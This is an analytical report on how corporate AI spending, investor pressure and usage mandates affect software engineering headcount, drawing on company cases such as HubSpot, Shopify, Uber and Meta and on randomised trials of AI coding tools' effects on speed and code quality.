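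The researchers ranked firms by how much they spent on AI per employee in the first three months after they began buying it. The top third grew their staff by about 10% over the next two years, while firms that spent little showed no clear change. Entry-level headcount at the heavy spenders grew by about 12%. Headcount rose in engineering, sales, administration and customer service, but the gains were concentrated in information firms, the group most relevant to software.

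This result counts against the idea that buying AI generally leads a firm to shrink. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the growth, because a firm that is already expanding has the money to buy AI and a reason to hire. For example, a software start-up with 100 employees might raise $20m and plan to employ 110 people two years later. If it bought AI subscriptions at once and spent the following months recruiting, its records would show heavy spending on AI and then 10% growth, even if the tools made no difference. Wood reports that hiring began to rise 6 to 12 months after firms adopted AI and attributes the delay to learning, but the time it takes to recruit people would produce a similar delay.

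In the British data in *Firm Data on AI*, firms whose workforce grew faster in 2025 were no more likely to use AI, which gives little support to the simplest version of the objection, that growing firms are the ones that adopt it. Larger, higher-paying and more productive firms were more likely to use AI, however, which suggests that adopters were stronger businesses to begin with. The British question also covered only whether a firm used AI at all, so growing firms might still spend more on it than others. A stronger study would compare firms that were advertising similar numbers of jobs before they bought any AI.

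The Ramp study also set a low threshold for heavy spending, at about $30 per employee a month, or $360 a year. The example firm spends $3m on AI for its 240 remaining engineers, or $12,500 each. Any firm with two full years of records by June 2026 must have started buying AI by mid-2024, when coding tools could do much less on their own. The study is therefore a poor guide to what a firm will do once AI agents can take over whole tasks.

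The growth at heavy spenders is compatible with the layoffs at well-known companies. Most American firms are small, so most firms in the sample probably are too. Small firms told Baslandze and colleagues that they expected AI to add jobs. A large, indebted, slow-growing software company has different reasons to buy AI. An average across more than 21,000 firms could easily hide cuts at a few hundred of them.

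### HubSpot's explanation of its cuts

HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, told staff on 6 October 2026 that it would cut about 660 jobs, or 7% of its workforce. *HubSpot to cut 660 jobs as the company pivots to AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes a letter from Yamini Rangan, then the chief executive, who wrote that the company had shifted from building software to "delivering outcomes" for customers with AI. She also wrote that the decision "is not driven by AI-related efficiencies". These statements can both be true, because Rangan denied that AI had made the work of 660 people unnecessary, but not that a new strategy built around AI had led to the cut. *HubSpot Axes 660 Jobs as AI Reshapes Company* (Puri, 2026) adds that HubSpot wanted a flatter structure, which usually means fewer layers of managers.

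Critics usually suspect companies of AI washing, by which they mean blaming AI for cuts made for other reasons. Rangan instead denied that AI was the reason for HubSpot's cuts, although blaming it might have made the company look advanced. She did so in a letter that HubSpot attached to a filing with the US securities regulator, where false statements carry legal risks. Both facts make her denial more credible than a claim that AI had done the work. She still had something to gain from it, since employees who believe their colleagues lost their jobs because of AI have less reason to help the company adopt it.

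The denial does not rule out pressure from investors. HubSpot's revenue in the second quarter was nearly $912m, 20% higher than a year earlier, but its shares had lost about 45% of their value since January. If each of the 660 jobs cost $200,000 a year, as an engineer does at the example firm, the cut would save $132m a year, or about 3.6% of HubSpot's annualised revenue. That would cover the expected charges of $65m to $75m, mostly severance, in six or seven months. A board worried about the share price could want that saving whatever it thought about AI, and so could a board that wanted to pay for a new product.

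Five weeks later HubSpot replaced Rangan with Brian Halligan, one of its founders. Halligan told Bloomberg that he did not want to see the company "swallowed up by a private equity firm or shrink" (Dina, 2026, *Co-founder Brian Halligan returns as HubSpot CEO, replacing Rangan*). He evidently took the possibility of a buyout seriously in November, but this does not establish that directors had it in mind when they approved the job cuts on 1 October. The shares rose 6% on the news (Mullick, 2026, *HubSpot co-founder Brian Halligan returns as CEO as CFO prepares to retire*), but one day's price change does not show how much of the rise reflected investors' opinion of Halligan and how much their opinion of Rangan or her strategy.

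HubSpot's later spending will be better evidence than anyone's account of why it cut staff. If the company soon hires a similar number of people to build AI products, Rangan's explanation will look right. If its payroll stays lower and its operating margin rises by three or four percentage points, the cut will have served investors who wanted higher profits, whether or not that was its purpose. The new US rule on reporting employee pay should make payroll easier to track in HubSpot's annual report for 2027, although outsiders may still have to estimate what the company spent on engineers before the cut.

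## How targets reach engineering teams

Operating margin targets usually reach engineers as rules about their work, such as when a team may hire, how much it should use AI tools and what it may spend on them. Managers seldom mention investors when they explain these rules to staff, so anyone who wants to trace a rule back to a financial goal has to compare it with what the same managers tell shareholders.

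### Permission to hire

In March 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, sent his staff a memo that he later posted online. He wrote that teams that want more people "must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI" (Fortune, 2025). He suggested that they imagine AI agents had already joined the team.

Lütke did not mention investors, costs or profit in the memo. He wrote that Shopify had to stay ahead for the sake of its merchants, and that in a company growing by 20% to 40% a year, everyone has to improve at least as fast. Shopify's chief financial officer, Jeff Hoffmeister, has since described tight hiring to shareholders in financial terms. On its second-quarter earnings call, Shopify (2026) reported that revenue had grown by 34% to $3.6bn, while operating expenses as a share of revenue had fallen by nearly four percentage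 points to 34%. Hoffmeister credited the lower share mainly to discipline over headcount. At that level of revenue, the drop is worth roughly $140m a quarter.

The memo may explain little of the fall in Shopify's headcount, which began before the memo was written. Shopify had about 8,100 employees at the end of 2024 and 7,600 a year later, according to The Logic, but it had been laying people off in small batches for years. Wealth Professional's *Shopify's strong quarter wasn't enough to save its stock* reports that on the previous quarter's call, Hoffmeister described headcount as slightly down for three years in a row. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told the same analysts that an AI coding tool had helped the company ship more than 300 products and features in a year without adding staff. That figure doesn't show how well they worked after launch.

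Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* objects that teams cannot prove a negative. This could be hardest on teams that maintain existing software. Suppose a team at a payroll software firm wants another engineer to share its overnight alerts. An AI agent can read error logs and suggest repairs, so the team cannot show that AI can't do the work, even if the team needs a person who knows the system and can take responsibility for a decision. A team that wants an engineer for a new product can support its request with a sales forecast instead.

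One defence of the rule is that managers have always had to justify new hires, and Lütke only added a question. If Jensen was right that managers like to run large departments, they are also poor judges of how many people they need. The rule's effect depends largely on how readily senior managers accept the answers. Headcount figures do not include the requests that senior managers refused or the ones that teams never made.

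Tight hiring may also be helping Shopify pay for AI in its products. Dow Jones' *Shopify Squeezed by AI Compute Costs, Pre-Holiday Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) reports that Shopify expected fourth-quarter gross profit to grow more slowly than revenue, and operating expenses to be only 29% to 30% of revenue. Dow Jones attributes the slower profit growth to the cost of AI, but another possible cause is the growth of Shopify's payments business, which Hoffmeister gave as the reason for a similar gap in August. Holiday sales also lower expenses as a share of revenue in any fourth quarter.

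### Rankings by AI use

A usage mandate is a rule or target from management that employees use AI tools. Lütke's memo included one and added questions about AI use to performance and peer reviews. Meta's head of personnel told employees in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Companies often measure AI use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Suppliers charge by the token. Some companies have ranked employees by token use, and engineers call competing to use more tokens "tokenmaxxing".

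An employee at Meta built a ranking of more than 85,000 colleagues by AI token use. Together they used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimated that this would cost $900m at Anthropic's list prices, or more than $10,000 per employee, though Meta probably pays far less. The Decoder reports that some employees left AI agents running for hours to raise their totals. The ranking disappeared in April 2026, two days after the press revealed it. Meta told Fortune that the employee had chosen to take it down. The company also has an official dashboard of engineers' token use.

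Engineers at other companies told Orosz how they inflate their figures. Microsoft has ranked employees by token use since January 2026. One engineer there, who had joined fairly recently and worried about job security, asks an AI tool questions that the documentation already answers, even though the reply takes ten times as long. The engineer also has the tool build feature prototypes and then throws them away.

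Salesforce set a minimum that it expected engineers to spend on two coding tools, Claude Code and Cursor. In April, the minimum was $170 a month. Engineers can look up what any colleague spends. Many do so and aim slightly above the average, and some ask the tools to build products unrelated to their jobs. If every engineer spent 5% more each month than the previous month's average, spending would rise by about 80% in a year, even if nobody found a new use for AI.

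In May 2026, Fortune relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon employees were running AI on trivial tasks to climb a ranking. Amazon has since closed the ranking, saying it had achieved its purpose, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. One admitted to cheating after managers complained that they were not using AI enough.

These accounts come from a small number of mostly anonymous employees, so nobody can tell from them how much of the total was padding. But they fit Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, in which rewards for measured work draw effort away from unmeasured work. Token counts measure how much an engineer uses a model, not whether anyone needed or checked the result.

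Padding mostly wastes money and time, because customers never receive a discarded prototype. Shipping code to raise one's numbers, however, can make products less reliable. A Meta developer told Orosz that careless AI-generated code seemed to have caused some of the company's incidents, and guessed that the engineer behind one of them cared more about the amount of code than its quality.

Padding also makes it harder for managers to judge the tools. If a third of a team's tokens go to make-work, its AI bill overstates how much real work AI does. A manager who sees heavy use and no extra features may wrongly conclude the tools are useless. Another may see the same figures, assume AI now does much of the team's work, and cut too many people.

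No manager quoted in these accounts gives investors as the reason for a ranking, and companies may have other motives. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested heavily in AI, so they have reason to show that their own staff use it. One long-serving Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted records of real programming work to train its next coding model. Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, so it has a commercial interest in their use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer paid $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

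### Learning by use

Managers have a reasonable case for making engineers practise using AI. Lütke wrote that using AI well is a skill people learn through heavy use, and that many give up when their first attempt disappoints them. He had previously only encouraged staff to experiment, but decided this was too weak. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* adds that employees who experiment may find valuable uses that management would not have thought of.

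Engineers can be short-sighted too. If learning a new tool takes 40 hours and then saves two hours a week, an engineer recovers the time after 20 weeks. But an engineer with a deadline every week has good reason to keep putting it off. A mandate can end the delay. This argument for mandates is weaker once most engineers have learned the tool, because a ranking then rewards only further use. Amazon's official reason for closing its ranking is consistent with this.

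A manager at a healthcare company of about 500 people told Orosz that the company ranks engineers by monthly AI spending and wants them to spend more. The company's traffic was growing more than tenfold a year, and the same team had kept the systems running with the help of AI tools. Defenders of small teams predict this result, but this is one manager's account, with no record of failures included.

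Shopify kept its ranking of engineers by AI use but renamed it. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, told Orosz that it is now called a "usage dashboard" so that people won't compete to top it. Thawar asks the heaviest users what they are building, which makes it embarrassing to inflate their usage. An automatic cut-off stops an engineer's access if spending jumps within a day, and the engineer can restore it if the jump was deliberate. The cut-off has caught runaway agents and uncovered faults in Shopify's own systems. Thawar has also learned more from seeing who had the highest cost per token than from seeing who used the most tokens, because the expensive tokens often came from engineers doing in-depth work.

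Other companies have backed away further. According to Fortune (2026), Duolingo's chief executive, Luis von Ahn, reversed his position in 2025 and said he did not expect AI to replace his employees' tasks. Microsoft reportedly began cancelling most of its direct licences for Claude Code in May 2026 and moving engineers to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it may have switched more because it prefers its own product than because it doubts AI. By August, Hoffmeister was telling Shopify's shareholders that the company had moved from "reflexive use of AI" to "AI leverage", using cheaper models where it didn't need the best ones.

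### Payroll against AI bills

Uber is the clearest example of how AI spending can compete with payroll. It encouraged its 5,000 engineers to use Claude Code as much as possible and ranked them by use. By April 2026 it had spent its AI budget for the whole year. In May its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said on an earnings call that Uber would slow hiring to put more money into AI, according to Tech Brew. Autonomous agents were then producing about 10% of Uber's code, according to heise's *Uber finds AI investments increasingly difficult to justify*.

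Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, was less sure the exchange was worthwhile. The IET, a professional body for engineers, reports that he said the engineering department would have to start "making trades" between tokens and headcount. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that Macdonald could not yet connect the figures for AI use to, say, 25% more useful features for customers.

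Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that an engineer who uses two tools could spend $36,000 a year, compared with median pay of $330,000 for Uber's US software engineers. At that limit, AI adds 11% to the cost of an engineer, so it pays for itself if it raises the engineer's useful output by 11%. Macdonald's difficulty is understandable, because few companies could detect a change of that size.

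In August, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies asked Uber what had allowed it to add fewer people than planned, and how it chose between reinvesting the savings and letting them increase profit, according to the call transcript from Uber (2026). Customer Experience Dive (2026) quotes Khosrowshahi on the same call saying that productivity gains from AI should let Uber moderate its hiring. He also described cuts of about 10% to 20% in a few departments, but the only one named was customer service, not engineering.

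The link to investors is stronger at Uber than in Shopify's memo because Uber's managers explained the trade-off to shareholders themselves. But an analyst's question doesn't oblige a company to act, and Uber had already slowed hiring by then. Its overspent budget would have forced a choice even if its owners had been very patient.

Uber's AI spending has since become "broadly stable", according to its chief financial officer in Constellation Research's *Uber controls token spend, outlines AI use cases*. The company moved some tasks to cheaper models and let employees see what they spend. More employees now use the tools, so a company can expand its use of AI without continually spending more of the money that could pay engineers.

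Few companies spend close to Uber's limit. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, put the median software company's spending at $137 per engineer a year. Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, found that the median user's spending at a typical company rose from about $5 to $81 a month in ten months. Business Insider cites Ramp's average of $66.29 per employee at technology and media companies in May 2026. For another issue of *The Pulse*, Orosz interviewed people at 15 companies in April 2026, and some described far larger sums. The table converts these figures to yearly rates, assuming 220 working days a year for the daily figure.

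| | AI spending per person, per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Median software company | $137 | Tunguz |
| Average technology or media company | $795 | Business Insider |
| Median user at a typical company | $972 | Jellyfish |
| Salesforce's minimum target | $2,040 | Orosz |
| Seven developers at an AI start-up | $36,000 | Orosz |
| Uber's limit for two tools | $36,000 | Willison |
| Top 1% of software companies | $89,000 | Tunguz |
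| Heaviest users at a financial technology company | $110,000 | Orosz |

The lower figures differ partly because some cover all employees or engineers, while Jellyfish counts only people who use the tools. Even so, AI bills at most companies are too small to explain large job cuts. If all 300 engineers at the example firm spent Jellyfish's median, the total would be about $290,000, less than the cost of two engineers. If they spent at the rate of Tunguz's top 1%, it would be $26.7m, the cost of 133 engineers.

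Some small companies weigh AI against hiring. Orosz reports that a few fast-growing start-ups see no need for more staff, because AI tools let their existing engineers keep up with the growth. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, the founder Allen Pike describes discovering that his start-up's coding agents cost $10,000 a week. He noted that the same money would pay for a good engineer, and he cut the bill sharply within days.

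A budget records salaries and AI bills but not the time engineers spend checking what the tools produce. At the financial technology company in the table, the heaviest AI users spent $500 a day, and an engineer told Orosz that code review had become the bottleneck. Leaders encouraged teams to let AI review code, but this engineer's team would not trust it blindly. Performance reviews also rated developers on how well they used AI. This encourages developers to write more code with AI, while the number of people available to review it stays the same.

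Cutting spending on AI can also carry risks. A small European company told Orosz that it had moved its developers from Anthropic's more capable Opus model to the cheaper Sonnet, which it found quite good. An online retailer with about 2,000 developers forbids anything less capable than Opus 4.7 for coding, because a slight error that reaches customers could take hours to fix. Financial pressure could therefore affect reliability even at a firm that keeps all its engineers, by changing which model they use.

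Outsiders will struggle to see when a company shifts spending from payroll to AI. Hoffmeister told analysts that most of Shopify's internal AI spending is counted under research and development. If a company replaces a $200,000 engineer with $200,000 of tokens, its reported research and development spending stays the same.

The largest companies may also be cutting payroll to pay for data centres. In October 2026, Microsoft offered about 60,000 employees, roughly a quarter of its workforce, money to leave voluntarily. In *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees amid AI investments*, the reporter Deutscher (2026) infers that the offer may free funds for data centres. Some engineering teams have reportedly chosen not to take part.

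### Private equity programmes

A private equity fund that owns a whole company can pursue its goals there directly by sending in its own specialists. PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report on Ode, a company that the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman formed with Anthropic in a $1.5bn partnership. Ode has about 160 AI experts who work inside companies that the funds own, and it plans to sell their services to other companies. OpenAI has started a rival venture with $4bn of investment led by another private equity firm, TPG.

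Investors pay for the programme, so their role in it is clear. Its effect on engineering is less certain. A visiting team of senior engineers could help a company automate its tests, which would make small teams safer, but it could also help the owner find jobs to cut. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money when companies use more AI, so specialists from their ventures have a reason to recommend it even when an ordinary program or another engineer would do the job better.

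The funds answer to investors of their own, such as pension funds and insurers. Singh and McNeely (2026), in *Software Buyout King Orlando Bravo Attempts an AI-Era Reboot*, describe how Orlando Bravo is trying to prepare his firm, Thoma Bravo, for AI while reassuring its investors. Thoma Bravo specialises in buying software companies. It lost more than $5bn on Medallia, which runs online customer surveys, and the fund that held Medallia has lagged behind its rivals. Investors now worry about other software companies it bought at high prices when borrowing was cheap.

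Bravo therefore has a strong reason to want higher profits and a convincing AI plan from the companies Thoma Bravo still owns. But the Medallia purchase relied heavily on debt, and more AI or fewer engineers might not have saved it. A heavily indebted company might cut engineers to meet its interest payments whether or not AI could do their work.

The private equity firm Astorg claims that teams at its software companies are roughly three times as productive as before, and that specific development cycle times have improved by up to ten times (Didymus, 2026, *AI boosts software productivity by up to 10x*). Astorg will want to sell these companies, and buyers will pay more for them if they believe the claim. Astorg also argues that companies must redesign how they operate to get the larger benefits.

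Such a claim attracts owners because it implies large savings. If the example firm's engineers became three times as productive, 100 of them could do the work of 300. Cutting the other 200 would save $40m a year before the cost of AI, raising the firm's operating margin from 10% to 30% and its Rule of 40 score from 22 to 42. But if productivity had risen by only 50%, the firm would need 200 engineers for the same work and would have cut 100 too many.

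Making one step of a project ten times faster speeds up the whole project by much less. Suppose a change to how a program calculates overtime takes ten days, including three days of writing code. If AI makes writing the code ten times faster, the change still takes 7.3 days. To finish three times as fast, the team would also have to speed up design, review, testing and release.

An engineering team could shorten its cycle time by running its tests on more computers or by running fewer tests. An owner's dashboard would show the same reduction either way. To tell the two apart, the owner would also have to track the change failure rate, for long enough to catch faults that take time to appear.

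## Experiments on AI coding tools, speed and quality

Astorg claims that its engineers are about three times as productive as before, but a comparison with the past cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of new managers, cancelled projects or a better year. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning the tool at random, so that with enough participants, the groups differ on average only in their access to it. Researchers have used such trials to measure how quickly people finish programming tasks, how many code changes they complete and, less often, how good the code is.

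### Trials from 2026

The most recent trial of programming work is a pilot by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. The pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to work with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same program, which further trains an existing AI model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

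Everyone in the pilot used AI, so the pilot measures the gain from one model to the next, not the total gain from AI. The task also suits an agent unusually well, because the agent can make a change, time the program and try again. Timing a payroll program would not show an engineer whether a change to its overtime calculation was correct.

*Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports an Anthropic experiment in which 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted a coding agent received free access to Claude Code for two months. Over six months, they started 14% more data-based projects than a control group, but they did not submit or post more papers. The extra projects may still become papers, since six months is a short time in academic research. The result would also be consistent with AI speeding up the early steps while people finish the later ones at their old pace.

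The control group could also use AI, and 35% of them used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those who received Claude Code. The trial therefore compared somewhat more AI use with somewhat less. Anthropic sells Claude Code and had no commercial reason to want a disappointing result on papers, which makes that result more credible.

A much larger trial of programming has finished but has no published results. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) registered a one-day experiment with 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm, and expected about 5,000 to attend. They randomly assigned the firm's 4,250 experts and developers to work without AI, with GitHub Copilot limited to a small Claude model, or with Copilot and a choice of stronger models. The other 2,556 employees, from departments such as sales, all received AI. Everyone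 had seven hours for 14 tasks in an application whose code had never appeared online, and their work was graded with hidden tests.

Half of each person's tasks came as precise specifications and the other half as transcripts of interviews with a colleague with no technical background. The researchers predict that AI will help less with the transcripts, where someone first has to work out what the colleague needs. The trial should give some evidence about work that comes before coding. It will probably understate AI's benefit on easy work, because the researchers removed every task that the strongest model solved at its first attempt. It also cannot show whether the code would be easy to change a year later.

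### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known experiment in this field found that AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took an average of two hours each. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

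The researchers measured the change in time as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. A task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours and 23 minutes with it. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate adjusts for that.

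Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. A manager who surveyed these developers and reduced the team to match their answers would have removed people the team needed.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers said the tools lacked unwritten knowledge about how the code worked.

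Becker and colleagues found no sign that developers had worked more slowly in order to write better code. Code from the two groups of tasks looked similar in quality, and developers spent about as long revising it after review. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where they thought AI might save a lot of time. The sample was small, and the developers reported their own working times.

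One participant later described another weakness of the trial in a LessWrong forum post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. The developer admitted keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The developer found it plausible that AI had been a hindrance at the time, but found this much harder to believe of the models available a few months later.

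### Why METR changed its design

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The trial covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. With AI, tasks took returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference.

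Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called these data unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part. A lower pay rate of $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder. According to METR (2026), 30% to 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

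If developers keep some tasks out of a trial, it can miss most of the time AI would save. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time for eight of them by 10% and for the other two by 80%. The average saving is 24%, but if the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial measures a saving of only 10%.

Agents also made time harder to measure. A developer might give an agent one task and work on another until the agent finished, which left no obvious way to divide the hours between the two. METR concluded that AI probably sped up developers by early 2026, and by more than its estimates showed, but that the data were very weak evidence of how much.

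TFD (2026), an outside analyst, looked for larger gains in the same data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, and by 25% for the developer who benefited most. Developers could therefore predict, at least roughly, where AI would help. The analysis cannot account for tasks and people that never entered the trial.

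Questionnaires avoid the problem of refusals, but they again rely on respondents' beliefs, which may be mistaken. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong developers had been in 2025. The gap between speed and value matters for staffing because AI speeds up work on prototypes that engineers would never have built without it and that may be worth little.

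The design of the November pilot reflects these difficulties. Participants could not choose their task, so they could not hold back tasks that suited AI, and all of them had an AI model to work with. As a result, the design no longer measures how much slower the team would be without AI, which is the first thing a manager would ask.

### Field experiments at three companies

Companies can run larger trials than METR because they already employ the developers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. All three tested the 2022 and 2023 versions of GitHub Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as a developer typed but could not carry out a whole task.

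The main measure was how many pull requests a developer completed each week. A pull request is a code change submitted for review before it joins the shared program. The 95% ranges in the table are calculated from the standard errors that Cui and colleagues report.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Electronics company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Experiment | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | July to Dec 2023 | Sept to Oct 2023 |
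| What chance decided | Which people or teams got access | Which people got access | When each team got access |
| Effect on pull requests | +27% | +18% | +54% |
| 95% range | +2% to +53% | −19% to +55% | −30% to +138% |

Combining the three results gives an increase of 26%, with a range of about 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's result is clearly above zero on its own. More precise estimates count for more in the combined figure, so the electronics company's 54% has little effect on it.

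These are estimated effects of using Copilot, and many developers who could use it did not. Only 8.5% of those invited at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders months later raised the share to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues adjusted for this low uptake with the same kind of calculation that Bernstein used for stock-market listings. If an invitation raises recipients' average output by 10% and leads 40% of them to use the tool, using it must raise output by 25%, provided the invitation doesn't change the output of the other 60%. In this example, a manager who only offers the tool should expect a 10% gain.

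Newer and more junior developers at Microsoft gained more from Copilot than experienced ones. This fits METR's finding that AI helped least where people knew the code well, although the tools and measures differed. A firm that keeps only its senior engineers would therefore keep the people who benefited least from this version of Copilot.

The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, the share of pull requests that reviewers approved rose by about 10%, while the number of comments and conflicts with other people's code did not clearly change. At Accenture, the share of builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17%. The number of builds there nearly doubled, so developers may have been accepting suggestions and running them to see whether they worked. A failed build takes up a few minutes and never reaches a customer. None of the three experiments measured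 failures after release.

Microsoft owns GitHub, and two of the six researchers worked for Microsoft. The companies ran the experiments to decide how widely to adopt Copilot, so they had reason to want an accurate answer. METR's 2025 trial had no such connection to a vendor, and the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) counts it as the first independent randomised trial in the literature reviewed.

The results also differ because the researchers measured different things. METR defined each task in advance and timed how long it took. Cui and colleagues counted completed pull requests, which developers can increase by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. They argue that company habits keep pull request sizes fairly stable, which is plausible over a few months, especially if nobody is ranking developers by the number they complete.

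### Whether others can maintain the code

*Echoes of AI* (2025) tested whether code written with AI takes other developers longer to change, which could offset any time saved in writing it. The study had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, some with an AI assistant and some without. The application had about 2,000 lines of code, with a deliberate bug, untidy design and incomplete tests. In the second phase, different developers extended the resulting code without AI.

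The median time for the first phase was about 31% lower with AI, and about 56% lower among people who already used AI regularly. The second phase showed no clear difference between code written with AI and code written without it. Code by regular AI users scored at most slightly higher on an automated measure of code quality.

This counts against the claim that AI-written code inevitably leaves a mess for others to clean up. But the test covered only one round of changes to one small program, and technical debt builds up over many rounds. If each careless change made the next one 2% slower, nobody would notice after one round, but after 50 rounds a change would take about 2.7 times as long. The researchers also worry that people who rely on AI too much may lose track of how their programs work.

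Two other trials support that worry. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Students were randomly assigned either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Both used GPT-4.1, an old model by 2026 standards. Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

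All the students then had to extend their pages with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, because they started from more complete code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Students who pasted in the instructions and accepted every edit understood the least, although they may have been less interested in the exercise to begin with.

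Anthropic ran a similar trial in which 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library, a package of ready-made code. According to PPC Land, the engineers who used AI scored an average of 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. The AI group finished only slightly sooner.

*Echoes of AI* found that code written with AI was no harder for other developers to change, while students who used AI in the other experiment knew less about their own code. If both results hold in companies, AI tools are a greater risk to engineers' knowledge of their code than to the code itself. That would matter most at a firm that had just cut staff, because fewer people would remain to explain old decisions. An agent that could reliably explain the code would make up for some of the loss, but neither experiment tested whether a 2026 model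 could do this.

### From a faster task to a smaller team

Most trials time one person on one task, but the example firm's plan to cut 60 of its 300 engineers depends on all the work a team does in a year. *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026) reports that code-related tasks took up 30% to 40% of project time at a company that gave Claude Code to 500 staff. If the share at the example firm is 35%, AI would have to cut the time spent on those tasks by 57% to free a fifth of all working hours, assuming no other work takes longer. The 18% saving among METR's returning developers would free about 6% of working hours, or the time of 19 engineers.

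The company experiments gave a more favourable result because they counted each developer's output over whole weeks, including time spent in meetings. If every engineer completed 26% more pull requests, 238 engineers, almost exactly the number left after the cut, could complete as many as 300 did before. Given the uncertainty in the 26% estimate, the number needed ranges from 205 to 283. The calculation also assumes that everyone uses the tool, that pull requests stay as useful as before, and that somebody has time to review them.

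The assumption about code review is the most likely to fail. METR counted the time developers spent on their own code, before and after review, but not the time reviewers spent. At Microsoft, some of the extra pull requests probably went to reviewers without Copilot. If reviewing them left those colleagues less time for their own code, the comparison overstated Copilot's benefit. A firm that gives AI to everyone has no separate group of developers to do the extra reviewing.

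Studies that follow whole firms or projects lack random assignment, but they can include effects on code review and releases. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms and found that adopting AI agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, while reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. It detected no rise in finished work and no change in employment, but its data could not rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in engineering jobs. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also found much smaller gains in software releases than in code. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) found that a project's most experienced members took on the extra review.

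Writing code faster does not reduce the time engineers spend on call. Suppose the example firm has 30 teams of ten, and each team always has one person on call for its own part of the product. Each engineer is then on call for 5.2 weeks a year. If the teams shrink to eight, that rises to 6.5 weeks. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) felt that they fixed live failures faster when they knew the code deeply, so if engineers learn less from their work, each alert could also take longer to resolve. AI agents may reduce the burden by diagnosing faults before an engineer responds, but the trials described here did not measure this.

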